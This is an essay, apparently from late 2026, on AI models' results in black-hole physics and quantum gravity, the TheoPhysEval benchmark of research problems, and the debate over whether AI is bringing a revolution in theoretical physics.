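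In the same paper, Aharony, Frumkin and Mehl also expect a new phase at intermediate energies if the torus is much larger than the AdS radius. This phase is a regular lattice of black holes spread over the torus. Its entropy grows in proportion to its energy, so its temperature is nearly constant, but they do not know whether that temperature is above or below 1/(2πL). If it is below, the theory has too many light states to meet the usual condition, and the transition need not follow the standard pattern. So even when two well-understood limits of a theory agree, the theory may behave differently elsewhere. There is no particular sign of this in the N=4 theory, but nobody can calculate the order of its transition at intermediate λ.

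### A universe without a box

These results are not about the black holes that astronomers observe. The universe has a positive cosmological constant and no reflecting edge. Its black holes form when stars collapse, and no heat bath holds them at a chosen temperature. A positive b would not have changed anything that telescopes or gravitational-wave detectors record.

Supersymmetry is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because pure Yang–Mills theory has no supersymmetry and its b is also negative. Theorists use the N=4 theory here mainly because they know its gravitational dual, whereas nobody knows the dual of the theory that describes protons.

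The first result is therefore best read as a fact about one well-defined theory of quantum gravity in a universe unlike ours. It is still useful, because very few such theories exist. Any direct description of strings in a tiny AdS space that is found later will have to reproduce −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ².

### What a search for pure gravity gains

The second result, the exact limit of the spinless method at large c, could not have ruled out pure gravity in three dimensions. Pure gravity, if it exists, should have a gap of about c/12, and physicists already knew that the method could not prove a large-c bound below that. A limit of exactly c/12 would have proved that pure gravity, if it exists, has the largest gap possible at leading order. A higher limit, such as the c/9.1 that numerical work suggested, would leave that question open and show that no cleverer use of the same equation can settle it.

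The result is thus a reason to change tools, but it also gives a way to check whether a real CFT could reach the limit. The zeros of the best functional give the energies such a theory would have. If the number of states at any of these energies is not whole, or the states cannot have whole-number spins, no real CFT reaches the limit.

Finding a theory of pure gravity is a separate problem. In 2007 Alexander Maloney and Education Witten tried to do this directly by adding up the contributions of the known smooth three-dimensional spacetimes. The total respects the modular symmetries, but it has a continuous range of energies, which an ordinary CFT on a circle cannot have. This fault would not show up in the spinless bootstrap.

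Other physicists are trying to build CFTs numerically. In his June 2026 talk *Descending into the Modular Bootstrap*, Thaler (2026) treated building two-dimensional CFTs as an optimization problem for machine learning, and reported an "apparent" obstruction to building those with a small central charge and a large gap. A failed search suggests that such CFTs may not exist but doesn't prove it, and ordinary gravity requires a large central charge. Still, searches like this address whether any CFTs exist below the upper bounds, which the bounds themselves don't show.

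### Farmer's argument that AI cannot solve quantum gravity

On 20 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's post, the science writer Hontas Farmer attacked the idea of "solving" quantum gravity by computer. In *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, Farmer (2026) argues that a valid proof settles a question in mathematics, but a physical theory has to describe this universe. A consistent theory may describe some other universe, so only observation can show whether it describes ours. Physicists already have elaborate candidates, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity (which starts from quantum states of space itself), but they lack an experiment to decide between them. An AI model could write down another candidate, perhaps a better one, and it would face the same problem.

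Farmer's example is general relativity. The theory gave the right value for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers had known that number for decades. A stronger test came in 1919, when observers of a solar eclipse measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein had already predicted that it would be twice the Newtonian amount.

Neither b nor the bootstrap limit is a claim about nature. The objection is right about headlines, but it applies less well to Anthropic's statement that the two problems "concern black holes and the search for a theory of quantum gravity."

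The best reply to Farmer, I think, uses the same eclipse.

In 1911 Einstein published a smaller deflection, equal to the Newtonian one, and he corrected it only in 1915, once he had the full theory. A German expedition set out to measure the deflection at an eclipse in 1914, but the war stopped it. If it had succeeded, it would have tested an incorrect prediction. Observations can test a theory only after somebody has worked out what it predicts, and in quantum gravity much of that work remains to be done.

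Physicists can also rule out candidate theories without any data, because an inconsistent theory can't describe any universe. They already use untested calculations as standards. Nobody has measured the temperature or entropy of a black hole, yet almost every theorist expects a theory of quantum gravity to reproduce Hawking's formulas for them.

This reply shows that calculations can be progress, but not that these two are progress towards the right theory. Farmer's argument still holds on that point, because neither result favours string theory over loop quantum gravity or predicts a value that astronomers could look for.

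Some specialists in holography draw a similar line when they talk about AI in general, though they were not judging Claude's two results. Juan Maldacena, who proposed the duality, told Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, that many physicists find AI helpful with "calculations that in the past were maybe too long." The calculation of b fits that description. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, spoke of reaching a ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do." Kagan-Kans adds that the most open questions in physics are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help with them. The question of what quantum gravity is in our universe must be one of them.

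### A black hole entropy formula derived with GPT-6 Astra

Chandrasekaran (2026) tried to answer that larger question in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, dated 23 November. It proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, without strings or a box. This is the paper he wrote with months of help from GPT-6 Astra.

The construction starts from a causal diamond, the region enclosed by light spreading from one point and light converging on a later one. These two light cones meet at a surface called the corner. General relativity constrains the data on the cones. Chandrasekaran solves these constraints classically, turns the remaining free data into quantum operators, and joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over the states on their shared boundary. As a test, he computes the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons on a light cone. The result is finite,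 whereas the usual expansion in powers of G gives an infinite one.

He then argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent states. A state whose corner has area A gets the weight e^(−A/4G), in natural units, and with Z for the sum of all the weights the entropy is

S = ⟨A⟩/4G + log Z,

where ⟨A⟩ is the average area. For a large black hole without spin or charge, log Z grows only as the logarithm of the area, so the first term, the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, dominates. At fixed mass the correction comes to (106/45) log(A/4G). Ashoke Sen had earlier found the same coefficient by a different method, which uses imaginary time throughout. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, the correction is about 420, compared with a main term of about 10⁷⁷.

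Oppenheim published his criticism on 26 November. He objects that A/4G appears in the entropy formula because it was already in the weights. The equation above shows this, since any system whose states have weights e^(−s) has an entropy of ⟨s⟩ + log Z. The weights come from an older argument, in which one continues a change of velocity at the corner into a full rotation. Chandrasekaran does infer that if large areas keep a fair share of the total probability, there must be about e^(A/4G) states near area A to make up for their tiny weights. But this inference works backwards from the weights and does not identify the states.

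The agreement with Sen checks a limited part of the theory. Both calculations obtain the logarithm from small quantum fluctuations around the same classical black hole. A mistake in that approximation would probably have made the results disagree. But they might still have agreed if there were a fault in the full theory, which is the new part of the paper.

Oppenheim's other objections go deeper:

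- The proof that a diamond has finitely many states assumes a finite trace (a finite sum of the weights), and so assumes what it sets out to show. Chandrasekaran presents the finite sum as a consequence of the proof, but the proof does require a related sum over states to converge.
- A quantum theory of gravity must not depend on how one labels points in spacetime. The paper imposes this property as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all the axioms together.
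- The derivation of Einstein's equations at low energies uses a Hamiltonian operator that the paper never constructs.
- There is more than one way to solve the restrictions classically before quantizing, and the resulting quantum theories will almost certainly differ. Imposing the restrictions after quantizing may give yet another answer, and the paper does not compare the two.

Antipov accepts the classical part because the restrictions become ordinary differential equations with exact solutions on light cones. He notes that the theory is also limited because it contains no matter and does not yet make new predictions for experiments to test.

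The objections about the axioms and the Hamiltonian are the most serious, because the entropy formula means little if the theory behind it does not exist. Chandrasekaran could answer them by constructing the operator and a working example. Claude's calculation of b does not have this problem, because physicists had already agreed on the definition of the N=4 theory.

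## Whether AI is bringing a revolution in physics

People who talk about an AI revolution in physics can mean at least three things: that AI makes familiar kinds of calculation fast and easy, that it solves problems experts had left open, or that it finds new concepts and theories. Someone who uses AI for every calculation can still doubt that it will produce a theory like general relativity.

Claude's value for b is relevant to whether AI makes calculations easier, and also to whether it can solve open problems, because nobody had finished the work in 23 years. The exact limit of the spinless bootstrap is relevant mainly to the question of open problems, because no known procedure would have produced it at large c. Neither result contains a new theory, since physicists had defined the N=4 theory, its effective action and the modular bootstrap long before.

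Little of this debate mentions the black hole results. One commentary that does, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅) on 4 December, sorts physics by whether a "referee" can tell right answers from wrong ones. It puts Claude's results among the mathematical problems where Lean or an independent recalculation can serve as the referee. According to the commentary, quantum gravity as a whole has no referee, and AI has yet to lead a major discovery anywhere in physics.

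### Calculation at three dollars a problem

In October 2026, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research problems from across theoretical physics. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that Suvrat Raju, one of the test's two coordinators, was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind that spring. He had given a leading model a problem of his own, which it got wrong but corrected with only a few hints.

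Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of DeepMind then asked specialists for problems from current research, with answers that are easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Most contributors altered a problem from a recent paper of their own so that the published answer no longer applied. The coordinators did not want important open problems, and advised anyone who had solved one to publish the solution instead.

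One of the 50 problems is to find the Page time of a black hole in four-dimensional AdS, roughly the moment when information starts to come out in the radiation. Raju and others had solved the five-dimensional version in a 2020 paper. The solver has to know or find that paper, rewrite its equations for one dimension fewer and solve them by computer, taking special care at the two ends of the range, where the equations become singular. Raju needed about a day to do this, even though he had co-written the paper.

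Each agent received each problem in a single prompt, without hints, and usually had up to eight hours to work on it on a small virtual computer. It attempted the whole set twice, once with web search and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each agent solved and the average cost of an attempt with web search.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem |
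|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

Each condition was run only once, so small differences mean little. A score of 49 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems, so an answer could in principle have leaked to a model's developer.

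According to Kagan-Kans, Astra's score at first looked lower, at nearly 90%. When the team asked the experts about the remaining mismatches, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers agreed with Astra's. So roughly four or five of the 50 expert answers must have been wrong. If someone recalculates b by hand and gets a different number, the error could likewise be in the hand calculation.

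The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involves some play on the wording. The weaker agents made more ordinary mistakes. Gemini and GLM, for instance, applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged to the four-dimensional black hole, much as Opus 4.5 had copied its central formula from another system in Schwartz's project.

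Web search made little difference for most agents, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

Low scores on earlier tests had been one of the main reasons to think that AI was making less progress in physics than in mathematics. On CritPt, another set of research-level problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32%, and Astra did no better. But Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, reports that physicists at Yale regraded the answers to such tests and found the tests badly flawed. By their grading, the leading models were already close to the maximum score.

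Physicists' own accounts fit the higher scores. In October 2026 one of them reported that Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours, which Kagan-Kans compares with the year and 500 handwritten pages it had taken him. Andreas Karch, who contributed one of the wrong answers to TheoPhysEval, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it nearly always finds something to correct. (OpenAI gives him his subscription free.)

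By March, Schwartz had concluded, "There is no going back." He estimated that the C-parameter paper would have taken him one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone without AI. With Claude it took two weeks. That is 6 to 11 times faster than working alone, so the tenfold acceleration he claims is near the top of his own range, and it depends on his guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken. He thinks the paper may be the most important he has written because of how he wrote it, not because of its physics.

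The number of new preprints is one sign of the change that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Preprint submissions in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to 虎嗅's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). Annual growth had never passed 8% in the previous 20 years. More papers don't necessarily mean more progress in physics. Some researchers have always written papers by changing a few parameters in an earlier one, which is the skill TheoPhysEval measures.

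For calculations that take about a day, the revolution has happened. In b, the same kind of work, applying a known technique to a new case, extends to a larger calculation that the technique's inventors had put aside.

### Problems that experts had left open

A problem can stay open because nobody has the right idea or because nobody has the time. The nine-loop amplitude and b both seem to have stayed open for lack of time.

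Von Hippel, who set the nine-loop challenge, explains that he had put off forming an opinion about AI until a model passed a test of that kind. After Claude did so, he wrote on his blog, 4 gravitons, that the result mostly did not surprise him, because he had followed what scientists were already doing with these models.

He had thought the known recipe needed too much computing power and that someone would have to find a new technique, but the recipe was enough. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He puts the cost of Claude's work at around $1,000, less than the few thousand dollars in other accounts, and compares it with the $15 million that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. At least 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model, and the rest on the calculation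 itself.

He thinks this shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. Anthropic paid him for his time, which he says did not change his message. He has not seen the model's logs, but he expects any exaggeration to come out quickly because other scientists can run the same model.

His verdict applies quite well to b, although the nine-loop amplitude was the next step in an active research programme and b had been unresolved since 2003. The delay probably shows that the calculation was long and the reward small, rather than that the problem was deep. An expert would have had to give up a year or more of other work to learn one sign. AI changes that trade-off, and there must be many more calculations that specialists once judged correct in principle but not worth the trouble. Working through them could keep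 physicists busy for years, but the supply is limited unless somebody keeps proposing new ones.

The bootstrap limit is stronger evidence that AI can solve problems that experts could not. Several groups had worked on the large-c bound and published improvements without finding the exact value. The table compares the two November problems with those in TheoPhysEval.

| | Typical TheoPhysEval problem | Quartic coefficient b | Exact bootstrap limit |
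|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An expert's notes or recent paper | Aharony and colleagues, 2003 | Hellerman, 2009 |
| Method available beforehand | Yes | Yes, from the calculation for gluons alone | Only for related problems |
| Answer available beforehand | Yes, but unpublished | No, only its two possible signs | No, only a range |
| Way to check an answer | Compare two numbers | Known cases and a second calculation | Read the proofs |

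A test that grades only final numbers could not have included the bootstrap problem. Choosing what to prove is part of the work in such problems, and we cannot judge from a high score on TheoPhysEval how well an agent will do on them.

How much a result matters to physicists is separate from how hard it was to get. OpenAI's 1,147-page proof, for example, settles half of a Millennium Prize problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory exists in a mathematically exact sense. 虎嗅 reports that the proof passed review, but that physicists see it as confirming something they had always assumed. The sign of b was unknown until somebody calculated it, and either was possible, so in that limited sense physicists learned more from the much smaller result.

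In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) objects that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He was writing in October about mathematics, but the objection also applies to b.

The description is fair, but it is a weak argument against AI. Nearly every physicist starts the same way, with a supervisor's problem and a stack of papers. The description has also become less accurate, because AI models now produce some of the earlier work that new results build on. By the time Claude's bootstrap preprint appeared, the nearest solved problem was the sphere packing version, which an OpenAI model had solved.

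### New concepts and theories

There is little evidence for a revolution here, and the people who measured AI's skill at calculation agree. Chandra and colleagues offer three reasons why agents that solve problems so well have led no breakthroughs.

Most importantly, calculation comes late in research. Physicists first construct a theory, choose a question to ask about it, and turn that question into something they can compute. TheoPhysEval covers only what follows these steps. In the TheoPhysEval team's experience, agents are also poor at changing direction. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, but agents seldom do this well. Finally, agents asked to suggest new problems tend to focus on details that people find dull. Schwartz, who made the same complaint in March, thinks models have plenty of creativity but cannot tell which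 ideas are worth pursuing before trying them.

The claim about changing direction already has a counterexample from August, when Claude gave up on the Riemann hypothesis and solved a related problem that nobody had suggested. One case doesn't refute a general impression, but it suggests that this weakness may be temporary. Chandra and colleagues also stress that they could not quantify their impression and that other researchers may have seen something different.

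The November results do little to weaken the other two explanations. Aharony and his co-authors had already reduced a vague question about black holes to the sign of b, and Hellerman had turned one about the lightest object in a theory of gravity into an inequality. Claude started from these precise problems, which are like TheoPhysEval's but much harder.

Still, whether people call a result a breakthrough depends partly on luck. If b had come out positive, the N=4 theory would have had an intermediate phase with a gravitational counterpart that its discoverers could only describe as strange. The agents would have done the same work, and the press would have announced a new type of black hole. The absence of a great discovery is therefore weaker evidence about the agents' ability than it seems, at least while they have solved so few open problems in physics.

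Sous describes what a new concept looks like in practice. In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher wanted to understand phase transitions in three dimensions. Near its critical temperature, for instance, a magnet responds ever more strongly to a weak magnetic field, and the response grows as a power of the distance from that temperature. Theorists could not calculate the exponent in three dimensions, but in four it is simply 1. Wilson and Fisher treated the number of dimensions as a continuous quantity, 4 − ε, and for the simplest kind of magnet the exponent came out as

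γ ≈ 1 + ε/6.

Setting ε = 1 gives 1.17, and the true value is about 1.24. An agent could do this calculation today in minutes, but it might not think of studying a magnet in 3.9 dimensions, which is a strange idea with no obvious use. Sous's other example is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 guessed the quantum state of a vast number of interacting electrons because no computer could have derived it. Both Wilson and Laughlin won Nobel Prizes for their ideas, which left out most of the problem.

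Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, believes that language models are incapable of this kind of originality. Physics World reports that, at a meeting where both spoke, he replied to Schwartz that "LLMs generate the consensus response to hard questions", whereas physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus. TheoPhysEval is evidence against the strong version of this view, that models can only give the consensus response. Astra contradicted several experts about problems in their own specialities, kept to its answers and was right. But they disagreed about the result of a calculation, which can be checked. Departing from the consensus about which questions to ask is harder, and none of these projects shows an AI model doing that successfully in physics.

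A new theory of nature also has to be tested by experiment. Marcela Carena, who heads the Perimeter Institute in Canada, agrees with Farmer on this point, and told Chang that physicists have to test consistent theories against nature to choose between them. Human theorists face the same obstacle. Because of it, better AI models would speed up fundamental physics less than they have mathematics, unless they also speed up experiments.

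虎嗅 estimates that AI's achievements in physics are about 6 to 12 months behind those in mathematics. That seems plausible for problems with an exact statement and a checkable answer. A leading model failed to solve Raju's trial problem in the spring, the best agents solved about 60% of the early set by September, and Astra solved nearly all of it a month later. The comparison doesn't hold for new theories, because physicists have to wait for a telescope or an accelerator to test them, and mathematics has no such stage.

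### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argue that mathematicians' goal is understanding, and that a solution is only a proxy for it.

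In physics, completing a calculation used to be a good proxy for understanding, since a person could hardly get through three loops without learning how the theory behaves. The value of b, −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², settles what the N=4 theory does but doesn't explain why. Nobody had a general argument for the sign beforehand, and the number alone doesn't provide one. An argument that covered a whole class of gauge theories would be worth more than the number for one of them.

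The bootstrap limit does better by this standard. The proof shows that no version of the method can pass a certain value, so researchers can see why their improvements were getting smaller and where to stop. But it counts as understanding only once people have absorbed the proof, which takes specialists' time.

One reply to the medallists is that understanding can follow a solution, as it did when Parisi and Zamponi rebuilt Claude's flawed jamming proof. Something similar could happen with b. A theorist could have the same agents compute b in dozens of other gauge theories, with different numbers of scalars and fermions, and look for the point where its sign changes. Nobody would have attempted such a survey by hand. Physicists also sometimes want the number itself, as when they compute the proton's mass on a supercomputer to test the theory of the strong force.

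The medallists' complaint is stronger when it concerns which problems get chosen. A company that wants to show off a model will prefer a problem with a history and a clear endpoint, whether or not the answer helps anyone. Schwartz recommends a more benign form of this selection. In his October essay, he observes that academic scientists who try the models in their own work often find that their experience does not match the talk of revolution. His solution is to look for "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones best suited to what current models can do. This is sensible advice for getting results, but if scientists fit their questions to the model, its record will look better than its ability across physics as a whole.

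Physicists have always chosen some problems for convenience, though. They have spent decades on the N=4 theory, which describes nothing in nature, largely because they can calculate in it. The danger is that they forget why they chose it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when an answer is verifiable and what it can do on open-ended work. Both of Claude's problems had verifiable answers, so its results are not evidence that the gap is closing. The closest to an open-ended test that month was Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity, which took him months of dialogue with Astra and drew Oppenheim's objections about its foundations.

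The two results show that "verifiable" covers more than one might think. The agents had no answer key for b and no proof checker. They could check their work only against special cases and a second method, which is all that theorists normally have. If AI can work under those conditions, a large part of theoretical physics is open to it. More questions also become verifiable whenever somebody finds an exact form for a vague one. So far people have done nearly all of that work in physics, and optimists and sceptics probably differ mainly on how long that will last. Schwartz extrapolates, bluntly by his own account, that models will reach the level of a new PhD or postdoc by about March 2027. In Physics World, Ginsberg says that good questions are still entirely the physicists' domain, "at least so far".

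People can keep that role only if they learn it, and they have mostly learned it by doing calculations. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, and that supervisors should now set them only as exercises. They also worry about money, because theoretical physics used to need little more than time and a library, which helped poorer institutions compete, but harder problems will need larger computing budgets.

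Raju has stopped taking on new doctoral students for now, according to 虎嗅. Michael Brenner, who teaches at Harvard and leads AI research for science at Google, told Чанг that he wishes he were a graduate student now. Schwartz reports that he learns more than ever and never gets stuck, but he had decades of practice before he handed over the calculations. No one can know yet whether someone can acquire the same judgment by supervising agents from the start, because the first students to try it have only just begun.
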